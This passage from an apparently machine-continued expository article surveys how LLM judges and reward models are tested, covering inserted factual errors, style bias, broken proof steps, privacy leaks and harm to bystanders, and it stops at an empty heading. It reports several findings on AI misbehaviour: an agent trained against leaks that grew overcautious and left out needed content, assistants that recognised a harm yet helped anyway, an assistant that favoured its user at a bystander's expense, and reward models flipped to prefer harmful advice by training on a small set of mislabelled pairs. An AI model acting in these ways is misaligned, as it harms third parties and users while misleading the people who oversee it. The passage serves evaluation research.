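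The rubric also came with a scale from 1 to 3, and a coarse scale hides small changes. This alone doesn't obviously explain the improvement, because halving both rates, to 23% and 14.5%, would have lowered d-prime to 0.32. But the scale could have helped if most good answers got the top mark, since small fluctuations in the judge's opinion would have disappeared while serious errors still lowered the score. Extending the scale to five points slightly improved detection, but the researchers compared the two scales only on harmful edits, so the effect on false alarms is unknown.

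The choice between the two prompts depends on what happens after a low score. A developer who rechecks every answer that loses marks might accept the extra false alarms to detect more errors. In training, nobody rechecks the answers, so a penalty for a harmless rewording directly lowers the reward.

### Judges that withheld full marks

When given a reference, Llama 3 70B gave less than full marks to 95–99% of the altered answers in every group, which made it look like the best judge in the study. But when the researchers read some of its verdicts, they found that it rarely gave full marks even to very good answers. Only 13% of the control edits received full marks.

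| Judge with a reference | Factual errors marked down | Control edits marked down | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 87% | 1.20 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93% | 67% | 1.04 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89% | 37% | 1.56 |
| Prometheus 2 | 38% | 62% | −0.61 |

GPT-4-Turbo moves from third place to first when the models are ranked by d-prime. Prometheus 2 has a negative d-prime because it withheld full marks from harmless edits more often than from factual errors. Pooling the control edits may explain some of that, but Prometheus 2's training as an evaluator gave it no advantage here.

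Part of the problem is how a detection is defined. An answer with an error that scores 9 out of 10 counts as marked down even if the original would also have scored 9. Scoring the original in the same way and checking whether the error lowered the score would have distinguished a judge that found the error from one that was only strict.

### RM-Bench and the effect of style

FBI tests judges and changes only the quality of the answer. RM-Bench, which mainly tests reward models, also varies style. Each question has a correct answer and a flawed one, each in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting such as headings and lists. For chat questions, a language model made the flawed answer by inserting an error. For mathematics and programming questions, the flawed answers are a language model's failed attempts.

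Pairing each of the three correct versions with each of the three flawed versions gives nine pairs. In three pairs the styles match, in three the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in three the flawed answer does. The last group is the hardest for a reward model that gives higher scores to longer or more formatted answers.

A reward model that always prefers the more elaborate answer and uses correctness only to break ties would score 67%. It would succeed in the six pairs where the styles match or the correct answer is more elaborate, and fail in the other three. If it ignored correctness completely, it would score 50%. The design therefore exposes a reward model that can detect an error but gives more weight to style.

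ArmoRM, a leading reward model in 2024, averages 69.3% in a comparison by Xie, Huang and colleagues (*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, 2025), but its scores vary widely by subject. In the results that Chen and colleagues report for RIGHTDIFF, it averages 67.7%, with 92.4% on safety questions, 57.5% on mathematics and 53.1% on code. GPT-4o has a similar pattern, with 91.7% on safety and 63.6% on code.

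Scores have since risen sharply. Xie and colleagues report 85.7% for Claude 4 Sonnet without special instructions and 96.0% for a version of the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 with only eight billion parameters. RIGHTDIFF reached 76.1% in November 2026. Chen and colleagues call this the state of the art, but they did not compare it with the Skywork model.

The Skywork model scored 96%, so length and formatting rarely lead it to score a response with an error above a correct one in these questions. Other surface features can still matter. RM-Bench doesn't vary hedging, for example, which made several newer reward models much worse at picking the correct answer in the tests described earlier.

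### Broken steps in a mathematical argument

A solution can have a correct final answer even though one of its steps does not follow from the others. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested whether judges detect such steps. They started with 450 competition mathematics solutions in which human annotators had marked every step as correct and useful. A language model replaced one step in the middle of each solution with a plausible step that did not follow. One replacement changed "add 19x" to "subtract 19x".

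In the first experiment, the judge received the solution through the altered step and had to assess whether that step followed from the earlier ones. In the second, it received the whole solution and had to find the error. The researchers repeated both experiments on the unaltered solutions to measure false alarms. The d-prime values below are calculated from the researchers' hit and false-alarm rates.

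| Judge | One step: detected | False alarms | d-prime | Whole solution: detected | False alarms | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 2.66 | 94.2% | 40.4% | 1.81 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 2.15 | 88.4% | 49.3% | 1.21 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 2.15 | 89.3% | 54.9% | 1.12 |

When the models judged steps one at a time, DeepSeek detected more of the broken steps than any other model, but it also rejected nearly 30% of the correct ones. Mittal and Arike score each model by subtracting its false-alarm rate from its detection rate, and DeepSeek ranks last on that score. It ties with GPT-4.1 on d-prime, so the two differ mainly in how readily they report an error.

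Reading a whole solution produced many more false alarms. A longer text gives a judge more chances to object. The typical solution had 13 steps, and if o4-mini wrongly rejected 10.4% of steps independently, it would object to about 76% of sound solutions. It actually objected to 40.4%, which is lower but still high enough to make an objection weak evidence of an error unless errors are common.

The judges also identified the exact step containing the error in only 56–68% of solutions. When they chose the wrong step, it tended to be too early, perhaps because they stopped at the first one that looked suspicious.

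Errors in symbols were easier to detect than errors in words. The steps that o4-mini correctly rejected had a much higher density of mathematical symbols than those it wrongly accepted. It detected about 93% of changed numbers and 95% of changed operators, but only 81% of moderately reworded steps, a sample of just 37. A judge can check a changed sign against the previous line, but it has to understand the argument to reject a sentence that misstates why a method applies.

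These three judges date from 2025, and stronger models may do better. The test is also easier in one respect than finding natural mistakes, because the researchers left the steps after the altered one unchanged. Those later steps often still relied on the original step, so a judge reading the whole solution could notice the contradiction at the altered step or at a later one.

### Adding errors one group at a time

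A judge might detect an error without lowering the score further as more errors are added. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can We Trust the Judges?* with 100 questions that people had typed into Google. For each question, a language model paraphrased a correct answer and then added errors in four stages. One answer about American independence first gives the wrong day for the Declaration, then the wrong year, and by the last stage names Spain instead of Britain as the colonies' ruler.

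Two people compared a sample of these answers with versions by a human expert, without knowing which was which. They usually found the two versions equally suitable, and they preferred opposite versions in only 2 of 80 cases. The language model's edits therefore seem adequate, although the two people's ratings overall agreed only slightly more often than chance.

The researchers then measured how consistently scores fell as errors accumulated. They used Kendall's tau, which is −1 if the score falls at every stage and 0 if the order of the scores is unrelated to the number of errors. For six judges, all older open-weight models that also had the reference answer, tau ranged from −0.70 to −0.86. RAGAS, a program that splits an answer into separate claims and checks each against the reference, reached −0.95 using the small model GPT-4o-mini for the checking.

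Splitting an answer into claims keeps a judge from relying on an overall impression and missing details. But the test also suits RAGAS, which counts wrong claims, because the researchers made the answers worse by adding wrong claims. The example question asks who the United States won its independence from. The first three altered answers get dates and other details wrong but still say that the colonies left British rule. A judge that scores mainly on whether the answer is right could reasonably give all three similar scores and penalize only the fourth heavily.

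The study therefore shows that claim-by-claim checking tracks the number of errors well, but not that this number is the best measure of how bad an answer is. Testing that would require comparing the scores with how serious people consider each error.

### What the input has to reveal

The prompt and response contain enough information to find all the arithmetic errors in these tests, as well as ignored instructions, but they may not contain enough to find a false date. If an answer says that a small museum opened in 1957, the text is the same whether that date is right or the museum actually opened in 1962, so a scorer given only the question and answer must return the same score in both cases.

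The two texts in an edited pair differ, so the scorer can give them different scores. But unless it has learned when the museum opened, it has no basis for scoring the true date higher. It may give higher scores to round numbers or dates that sound old, but over many such edits these biases should favour the false date about as often as the true one, so its average penalty for falsehood would be about zero.

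The scorer can overcome this limit only if it learned the fact in training or can infer it from something else in the text. For example, it can infer that a date is wrong if the text says a website was founded in 1887. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) relate the limit to the data-processing inequality, the result in information theory that processing cannot recover a distinction missing from the input.

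When a reward model doesn't lower its score for a factual error, it may lack the relevant knowledge, or it may have that knowledge but give it no weight. A tester can distinguish the two cases by first checking that the underlying model can answer the question, or by adding a document that contains the answer. If the score still doesn't fall, missing knowledge is probably not the reason.

Many of the misses in FBI were probably not due to a lack of knowledge, since GPT-4-Turbo must have had access to most of the facts. It had written the correct answers itself and then inserted the errors on request. When it scored the answers later, it still failed to mark down more than half of the factual errors.

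### The same judge with and without a source

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, of the company Hosho, measured how much a source document helps a judge. In experiments published in October 2026, they gave the same judge the same answer and scoring instructions, once without the source and once with it.

One user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. A chatbot retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to answer. In three attempts without access to the passages, the judge found nothing wrong with this reply. With access, it identified that the first passage gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

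The clearest results come from Kumar and colleagues, who tested three judges on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge rejects and the share of supported claims it accepts, so guessing scores 50%. The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the document, and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. Their scores were within 2.2 points of each other in both conditions, although the most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

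Sometimes the document helped by reducing false alarms rather than by revealing more errors. In a set of news summaries, the judge without the article flagged 93% of the sentences that contained errors, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% and 31%, and d-prime rose from 0.63 to 1.51. Without the article, the judge flagged most sentences whether or not they were correct, like the harsh scorer in the earlier example, so its high detection rate was little evidence that it could recognize errors.

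Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 types of error by whether a reader could find them in the answer alone. Seeing the source raised the share of errors the judge found by an average of 21 points when all the evidence lay outside the answer, but lowered it by 10 points when all the evidence was in the answer. Much of that loss came from translations out of English, where the source may have distracted the judge from mistakes of style and grammar.

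A judge without the source found 65% of the errors on its own, but only 30% with help from a program that looked for contradictions within the answer, because the answers contradicted their sources but were internally consistent. A judge that detects most edits that leave a contradiction in the text may therefore detect fewer false answers that are consistent throughout.

A reference answer cannot always replace the source material. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a correct human summary along with the article, the share of correct sentences it flagged rose from 31% to 70%. A summary leaves out much of the article, and the judge apparently treated anything missing from the summary as unsupported. For short questions with one right answer, a reference answer raised balanced accuracy from 64.5% to 91.9%, compared with 85.2% for the source material.

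The judge had an even easier task in FBI's tests with a reference. The reference was the original answer, identical to the altered one except for the edit, so the judge could find most errors by comparing the two texts line by line. Developers who score new responses rarely have a reference that close.

Kumar and colleagues wrote down numerical predictions before running their experiments, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met their thresholds. Most of the failed predictions concerned the theory they used to explain the results. The difference between judges with and without a source appeared in all eleven collections that make up the 1,100 claims, although it was small for some long documents elsewhere in the study.

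A test can also produce natural errors by altering a source. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) changes a value in the passages that a language model reads before answering, then checks whether the answer repeats the false value. The judges get the original passages. The language model writes the whole answer around the false value, so no sentence left over from a correct answer contradicts it.

### What newer judges catch and miss

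Strong judges now catch most errors that are confined to one place and that a reader can check from the text. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), general-purpose judges detected 95–98% of the fallacies inserted into answers. That figure may be too high, because the researchers kept a fallacy only if GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 both agreed that it made the answer worse. The judges included models from the same two families, so the test may have excluded fallacies they would have missed.

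Judges still often miss less conspicuous edits. *MAWILE* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna as a judge on edits that lowered the quality of a text. When it scored on a scale, it responded correctly to 63–65% of these harmful edits and changed its verdict on about 6% of harmless ones. When it could only accept or reject, it responded to 41–55% of harmful edits and changed its verdict on 0.7% of harmless ones. D-prime is about 1.9 for scoring on a scale and 2.2 to 2.6 for accepting or rejecting, so the format with the lower detection rate again separated harmful from harmless edits better.

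The detection rate ranged from 41% to 55% because two language models wrote the edits. The judge, the texts and the kinds of edit were the same. A detection rate therefore depends on how subtly the editing model carries out its instructions, and a tester who uses only one editing model cannot see this.

In at least some tests, judges have become much less likely to penalise harmless edits. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares research proposals with copies that have either a subtle defect or a harmless rewrite in the same field. The judge declared a tie in all 120 comparisons with a harmless rewrite.

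Invented evidence can still mislead judges and reward models. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, adding fake citations changed about 30% of the verdicts of every general-purpose judge, even Claude Opus with extra reasoning. A citation to a paper that does not exist is a factual error, but it looks like a mark of quality. Automated searches have also found reward models that favour invented content. Overstatement is also a problem, as the test of scientific claims described earlier showed.

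Some apparent weaknesses come from faulty tests. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes an experiment in which one judge's accuracy seemed to fall by 32 points in Turkish but not in English. The researchers got the same result when they increased the sample from 50 to 500, and they had worked out a detailed explanation for it before they read the Turkish answers and found that a fault had cut them short. The larger sample gave the same result because it was produced with the same faulty method.

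An inserted error can be too trivial to deserve a penalty, so checking that it is present may not be enough. For medical answers, *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) therefore requires errors that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A language model checks this first, and clinicians review the results.

Judges are especially poor at noticing what an answer leaves out. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps from their mathematical solutions and asked the judges to rate completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% of the steps missing, the judges' average ratings were still between 2.9 and 3.3. GPT-4.1 gave an average of 2.2 when it could see the deleted steps. GPT-4.1's ratings are an imperfect standard because a reader can fill in some missing steps, but DeepSeek's ratings hardly followed them when only 10% or 30% of the steps were missing.

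An omission leaves no false statement for the reward model to detect. It also shortens the answer, so a model that favours longer answers may lower the score even if it doesn't detect that important information is missing. A tester can control for this by deleting an unnecessary sentence of the same length from another copy of the answer.

An evaluator may miss errors even when it has a complete reference answer. FBI gave GPT-4-Turbo the original answer along with the altered one. The model gave full marks to 52% of the answers that left out an essential fact, but to none of those that stated the opposite of a fact.

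## Tests with privacy leaks and harm to people outside the conversation

A false date or a missing step makes a response worse for the user, but a response that leaks a secret may satisfy the user while harming someone outside the conversation who never reads it.

Users' approval is a poor guide to privacy leaks and harm to third parties. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to play users with innocent or malicious motives for their requests, some of which involved private information. Participants reacted best to full compliance whichever motive they were playing. The researchers had screened out harmful content, so participants were not approving of real harm, but relying on their ratings would not have protected a victim.

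Annotators who put themselves in the user's place could have the same blind spot. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three sets of comparisons. The preferred responses offered more emotional validation but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research in which AI systems approved of users' actions more often than people did, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical.

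### Privacy depends on the setting

Unlike a factual error, a privacy leak can depend on who receives the information. A diagnosis that belongs in a letter to a specialist may not belong in a letter to an employer. In 2004 Helen Nissenbaum proposed the theory of contextual integrity, which defines privacy as the flow of information according to the norms of its setting. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) lists five things that these norms depend on: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition on which the sender shares the information, such as consent.

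*Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers apply contextual integrity to language models, gives the example of a patient who shares medical data with a doctor for a check-up. It argues that leaving out any of the theory's five parameters makes a verdict on whether the sharing is appropriate inconclusive. A prompt in a privacy test therefore has to include enough of the setting for the scorer to identify a breach.

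Researchers have built test cases for language models by changing the setting around the same information. In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026), a coworker knows about Jordan's chronic illness, and the person asking about it is a specialist, a relative, an employer, a stranger or a journalist. Jordan has given permission in all five versions, so it isn't obvious that the coworker should refuse anyone, even the journalist. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) changes more than the recipient. A photographer's picture of someone in traditional dress goes either to a cultural archivist or, without the person's knowledge, to an employer who is screening candidates.

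### A diagnosis in a message to colleagues

The same approach works for a scorer. Suppose a user asks for a short message telling the project team that Dana will be away for three weeks and that Omar will cover her work. The user also mentions that Dana is having treatment for Crohn's disease and is leaving Omar detailed notes.

Version A gives the dates and asks the team to send questions to Omar. Versions B and C each add one seven-word sentence. The scores below are invented. The last column shows the scores when the prompt also mentions that Dana is happy for the team to know about her illness.

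| Version | Added sentence | Score, no permission | Score, with permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B | "She is having treatment for Crohn's disease." | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| C | "She is leaving detailed notes for Omar." | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Comparing B with C isolates the effect of the leak, because C is a control edit. Without permission, B scores 0.4 less than A but 0.6 less than C. Adding a harmless sentence about Dana raises the score by 0.2, which offsets part of the penalty for the leak when B is compared with A.

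Both added sentences repeat information from the prompt. If the prompt did not mention the illness, version B would contain an invented diagnosis, and the score might fall for that reason. The first prompt also does not ask for the illness to be kept confidential. If it did, the test would measure whether the reward model enforces an instruction, rather than whether it penalizes a privacy leak without one.

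Dana's permission changes only the transmission principle. The recipients and the diagnosis are the same, but the disclosure is now proper and the score should not fall. B in fact scores 0.1 more than C, perhaps because the team finds the reason for an absence slightly more useful than news of some notes. That small advantage was also present in the first comparison, where it offset part of the penalty. Subtracting it gives the effect of the setting:

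$$[R_{\text{no permission}}(B) - R_{\text{no permission}}(C)] - [R_{\text{permission}}(B) - R_{\text{permission}}(C)] = -0.6 - 0.1 = -0.7$$

If effects are additive, this calculation removes the effect of every difference between the two sentences that doesn't depend on permission, which a control sentence alone can't do.

Permission has to make the disclosure acceptable without making it necessary. If Dana had asked the user to tell the team, C would lose points for omitting something important, which would exaggerate the penalty for the leak. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) varies whether a situation calls for the information separately from whether the person asking is entitled to it.

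A reward model that marks down any mention of illness might score B 0.6 below C both with and without permission. The gap without permission would make it appear to respect Dana's privacy, but subtracting one difference from the other would give zero. The result would also be zero for a reward model that ignores privacy and scores B 0.1 above C in both settings. Testers should therefore report the two differences as well as the result of subtracting them.

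### A danger passed to a neighbour

Suppose a user's patio floods whenever it rains. The user explains that the ground slopes down to a roadside ditch on the left and to the steps of a neighbour's basement flat on the right. A sound response recommends digging a channel along the edge of the patio that drains to the left.

The tester makes a subtle harmful version by changing "left" to "right". The patio still drains, and the length and tone stay the same, but the next storm could flood the flat while somebody is asleep in it. The obvious version ends "to the right, so that the water goes down your neighbour's steps instead". Its control has the same number of words and ends "to the left, so that the water goes into the roadside ditch instead".

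A reward model that penalises only the obvious version may give weight to harm to the neighbour but fail to work out where the water would go. The tester can check by putting that question to the language model the reward model was built from. Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Safety for Whom?*, which tests AI assistants for smart glasses. They ask each assistant who a requested action could harm and how, and separately check whether it helps. The assistants often identified a harm but helped anyway.

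The tester should also swap the two sides in the prompt, so that the ditch is on the right and the steps are on the left. Running the channel to the right is then the safe advice. If "right" still scores lower, the penalty is not a response to the harm to the neighbour.

Some of the penalty could reflect the user's own interests, since a neighbour whose flat floods may sue. The tester could also change the steps so that they flood the user's basement instead. A much larger penalty for that version would suggest that the reward model gives less weight to flooding the neighbour, although part of the difference could arise because the advice also fails to solve the user's problem.

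### What researchers have measured about leaks

No published study appears to have run either test on reward models with both a matched control and a change of setting. In the earlier phone-number example, two reward models stopped preferring a response after an edit made it less sensitive, but that was a single comparison.

The closest larger test was designed to look for the opposite result. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduces a family of leading reward models and the collection of 40 million comparisons behind them. Its developers took comparisons that contained personal details, removed the details or replaced them with neutral placeholders, and checked whether the reward models still chose the better response. The models did so in 99.46% to 100% of cases. The developers count this as a success because it suggests that the models judge a response by its substance and not by personal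 details.

The result does not show whether these reward models penalise leaks. If the better response leads by 4 points and a leak lowers a response's score by 0.5, removing the leak changes the score but not the ranking, and the developers report only the ranking. Also, more than 93% of the samples they checked contained at most indirect identifiers, such as age or gender, or fictional usernames.

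The developers' search shows that personal details are rare in the training data. A language model rated 4,739 of the 40 million comparisons, about one in 8,400, as moderately or highly sensitive. A search for identifiers could miss a case like Dana's, where a first name and a diagnosis are enough for her colleagues to identify her. Still, the count supports the earlier suspicion that the two responses in a training pair seldom differ in whether they leak something.

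*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) collects human judgements specifically about privacy leaks. Its 1,350 pairs of responses come from AI agents that act for a user after reading material such as emails and calendars. The scenarios are synthetic, and the researchers kept only those in which language models leaked sensitive information. In 3,516 annotations, 599 people marked whether each response leaked sensitive information, whether it omitted something the task needed, and which response they preferred.

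Pairs of annotators agreed on 78.4% of the leak labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.56. Some of these disclosures therefore have no agreed right answer to test a scorer against.

Judges agree with humans much more when they only have to decide whether a particular fact appears. *PrivacyBench* (2025) told a judge which secret to look for, and its verdict matched human review in 93 of 100 conversations. In *MuPPET* (2026), a judge and a human annotator checked 103 samples for leaks, and kappa ranged from 0.87 to 0.92. *CI-Work* (2026) reports that a judge matched the majority of three annotators in 88% of cases when deciding whether a workplace agent had used sensitive information. Most of the judge's errors were failures to detect subtle uses. High agreement here doesn't establish that a judge can tell proper disclosures from improper ones.

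Tamber and colleagues also compared three small language models as reward models, before and after training them on the human labels. The table shows how often each model predicted the annotators' preference, with ties allowed, and how often it correctly labelled a response as leaking or not. The test used 200 pairs held out from training.

| Model | Preference, before | Preference, after | Leak label, before | Leak label, after |
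|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.7% | 77.0% | 44.0% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.0% | 77.0% | 46.1% | 79.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 52.2% | 83.0% | 48.5% | 82.1% |

Before training, all three labelled fewer than half of the responses correctly. In the training data, 57.6% of the labels marked a response as leaking, so a model that always answered "leak" would probably have done better. Training helped greatly, but the pairs are ordinary responses rather than edited copies, so a reward model could have learned to prefer shorter messages, which have less room for leaks.

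Larger judges did better without any training on the labels. On 60 responses that the researchers had labelled themselves, GPT-5.5 reached a kappa of 0.59, close to the annotators' majority verdict at 0.62. Four judges averaged 0.45, which rose to 0.54 when they could read people's comments on another response to the same prompt.

Training can also make a reward model too cautious. Tamber and colleagues used a reward model whose training labels covered leaks and preferences but not omissions. When they trained Nemotron-3-Nano-4B as an agent with it, the agent's leak rate fell from 56.1% to 27.8%, but the share of responses that omitted something necessary rose from 53.4% to 62.4%. Testing the reward model on cases where disclosure is proper might expose this tendency before the agent is trained.

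*MosaicLeaks* (2026) studies research agents whose web searches can reveal private information when someone reads them together, even if no single search does. The researchers wanted a lightweight model to score the searches for leakage, but such a model did poorly when given only instructions, so they collected labelled examples to train one.

### Leaks traded for helpfulness

A reward model can penalise every leak and still prefer a leaking response, as the exchange-rate test showed. Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *PrivAct* that this is a general problem with rewards that add privacy and helpfulness together. Suppose the reward is helpfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, minus the share of sensitive items the response reveals. A response with a helpfulness of 0.9 that reveals one item in ten gets 0.8, while one with a helpfulness of 0.6 that reveals none gets 0.6, so training would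 encourage small leaks.

Their alternative makes privacy a condition for any positive reward. Let $L$ be the share of sensitive items revealed and $H$ be helpfulness. A response that reveals anything gets

$$R_{\text{leak}} = -\min(1,\ L^{\alpha} + H^{\beta} + b_1)$$

and a response that reveals nothing gets

$$R_{\text{clean}} = b_2 + (1 - b_2)H^{\beta}$$

An $\alpha$ below 1 penalises small leaks heavily, a $\beta$ above 1 favours very helpful responses, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants. For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 2$, $b_1 = 0.1$ and $b_2 = 0.2$, the clean response gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.49. The leaking response's penalty, which increases with helpfulness, is 0.32 + 0.81 + 0.1 = 1.23, so the response gets the minimum reward of −1.

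A drawback of the minimum is that, with these values, the helpful response gets −1 whether it reveals one item or all ten. The formula also relies on a judge to find the leaks. If the judge misses the one leaked item, $L$ is recorded as zero and the response gets 0.85, far more than the clean response.

Cheng and colleagues report that their method reduced leakage by up to 12.32% at similar helpfulness. The method trains several cooperating agents as well as changing the reward, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the reward formula. Their account of how helpfulness can offset a leak is an argument about reward design, and they did not test how much it does so in existing reward models.

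The interests of users and bystanders can conflict in a similar way. In simulations from *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), an assistant chose actions that benefited its user at a bystander's expense, even when actions that suited both were available. Giving the two people equal weight in the assistant's objective significantly reduced the user's reward.

### Harmful advice and harmful requests

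In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) tested how reward models score harmful advice that the user has not requested. They used 799 questions about subjects such as medicine, money and home safety, each with a sound answer and a plausible but harmful one, matched for length and hedging. Two Skywork-Reward-V2 models gave the sound answer the higher score every time. The model built on Llama scored it 37 points higher on average, nearly three times the standard deviation of the differences.

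These reward models can evidently penalise harm that no instruction mentions, but that harm mostly falls on the person asking or on someone they want to protect. In one example from the training data, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure, and the harmful answer is that there is usually no need to rush to hospital. Both the parent and the child need good advice, whereas the user with the flooded patio benefits from advice that endangers the neighbour.

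The two answers also differ in ways other than harmfulness, because a language model wrote them separately. Puri and Prakash note that their harmful answers tend to be more reassuring, so a reward model that gives reassuring answers lower scores would have an advantage.

Another 800 pairs come closer to testing harm to other people. They contain answers to eight open-ended questions, which have labels such as "quick buck" and "ruler of the world". The Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer in only 0.5% of the pairs. Bad answers to these questions could easily hurt others, but the results aren't broken down by who would be harmed.

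Puri and Prakash reversed these preferences with little training. After training on 1,000 medical pairs with switched labels, the Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer in 87.6% of the 799 pairs. After training on 1,000 such financial pairs, it did so in 97.6%. Its overall score on RewardBench 2 fell only from 83.8% to about 79%, and its score on the benchmark's safety questions fell by at most 11 points, so a model can score respectably on the benchmark and still strongly prefer harmful advice.

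Safety sections of benchmarks often test requests for harm instead. Developers may want stricter standards when nobody has asked for harm. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces principles that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. In them, Anthropic generally holds uninstructed behaviour to a higher standard than instructed behaviour, and compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect other people.

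The privacy category of the benchmark *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) has 317 pairs of responses to 40 prompts that seek a harmful answer. Accuracy ranged from 59.3% for Llama 2 70B to 85.6% for GPT-4o, and an earlier Skywork reward model scored 80.0%. In one example, a user wants an ex-partner's new address. Neither response provides it, so the pair tests how well each one declines. The one marked as better explains the privacy problem and suggests legal channels, while the other only refuses.

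GPT-4 decided which responses were better, and people agreed with its choices on 78% of a sample of pairs about harm. Zhou and colleagues also found that a reward model's ranking on privacy was only weakly related to its ranking on some other kinds of harm, so a good average safety score is weak evidence that a model does well on privacy. *Reward Auditor* (2025) found that reward models were generally fragile on the safety sections of two other benchmarks when researchers perturbed the inputs.

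Scorers can take the setting into account when the prompt describes it. Zheng and colleagues gave five reward models and GPT-4o innocent-looking requests paired with a benign or malicious motive. When the motive was malicious, most of the scorers switched from favouring compliance to favouring refusal. On a separate set of requests that looked harmful, two of the reward models ranked full compliance first whatever the motive. These tests all concern harm that the user wanted or seemed to want.

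The same is true of Han and colleagues' 2,902 requests, sorted by who would be hurt. Gemma 4 E4B gave unsafe help with 62.9% of the requests that would hurt the user and 50.7% of those that would hurt another person in view. Training to please users has evidently not made this assistant less careful with other people than with its user. However, Gemma is an assistant, not a scorer, and a request to hurt somebody is itself a warning sign.

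Strong scorers would therefore probably penalise advice to send water down a neighbour's steps, since the wording makes the harm plain. We have much less reason to expect a penalty when only "left" becomes "right", because the user means no harm and the scorer has to infer who lives at the bottom of the slope.

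## How much of what people care about the tests cover

Suppose a reward model lowers its score for every defect in a test, including false dates, leaked diagnoses and water sent down a neighbour's steps. Whether its score reflects everything people care about depends on three kinds of coverage:

- **Coverage of a list** is the share of the listed defects that the scorer penalises.
- **Coverage by the list** is the share of the qualities people care about that the list includes.
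- **Coverage of situations** is the share of relevant topics, languages and degrees of severity in which the tester tries each defect.

A published score covers only the qualities its benchmark tests. FBI's detection rate, for example, covers 22 kinds of alteration, none of which is a privacy leak. Breaking a score down by subject gives a little information about how results vary across situations. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to rely less on features such as formatting and tone, and tested them on RM-Bench. Their smaller model's overall score rose from 69.0% to 73.1%, with a gain of 8.2 points on safety questions but only 0.8 on code. Neither the overall score nor the breakdown shows how many important qualities the benchmark leaves out.

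A reward model's preferences can also change with the kind of prompt. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) tested one of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models for a preference for lists. The model strongly preferred lists in answers to 64 requests for how-to guides, but not in answers to 512 varied prompts. A tester who used only the varied prompts would have missed the preference.

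Covering every situation quickly becomes impractical. Trying 22 defects in ten topics, five languages and three degrees of severity means testing 3,300 combinations, each of which needs many edited responses. Testers can list the combinations they tried, but not the qualities nobody thought to include.

### The argument from unnamed qualities

The case against relying on a perfect result has three premises:

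1. A test can vary only qualities that somebody has named.
2. Some qualities that matter have not been named.
3. Success on the named qualities is evidence about the others only if the named qualities resemble them.

Therefore, a perfect result does not show that the score leaves nothing out.

The first premise is nearly true by definition for edited responses, because whoever makes an edit has to know which quality to change. But the name of a quality can cover cases the tester hasn't thought of. For example, a language model asked to add advice that would harm somebody else may write about a blocked fire escape or a forged reference. The premise also applies only to tests that edit a chosen quality. Someone can instead start by looking for responses with undeserved scores, then work out what is wrong with them.

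New lists keep adding qualities that older ones lacked, which suggests that people care about some qualities nobody has named yet. New products also create new ways to cause harm. For example, someone writing a list for chatbots had no reason to include harm to a person standing in front of somebody's smart glasses. Long lists make omissions less likely, but even the 329-item rubric that Gaebler and colleagues use could be incomplete.

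People may name the worst harms first and leave out only trivial ones. This is plausible for harms that people have already suffered, but less so for new ones. A quality is also much more likely to be missing from one particular list than to have escaped everybody's notice, so a tester can miss fewer qualities by combining lists from people with different concerns.

The third premise can be made exact with a formula from Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose a scorer is either careless, meaning that it ignores many unlisted qualities, or careful, meaning that it ignores few. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a careless scorer fails on any one listed category, and $q_0$ the chance that a careful one does. If the results for different categories are independent, then a perfect result on $n$ categories multiplies the odds that the scorer is careless by

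$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

If a careless scorer fails 10% of listed categories and a careful one fails 2%, passing all 22 categories multiplies the odds that the scorer is careless by 0.15, so even odds become about 6.5 to 1 that it is careful. But if both kinds fail 5% of listed categories, $\Lambda$ is 1 and a perfect result is no evidence that the scorer is careful, however long the list.

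So the third premise is right, but resemblance comes in degrees. It matters how often scorers that ignore unlisted qualities also fail on listed ones. Zhou and colleagues found that rankings on privacy were only weakly related to rankings on some other harms, which suggests that the connection can be weak.

The argument is valid, but it shows only that a reward model with perfect test results could miss something people care about. Perfect results can still make such an omission less likely.

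### What 22 successes would show

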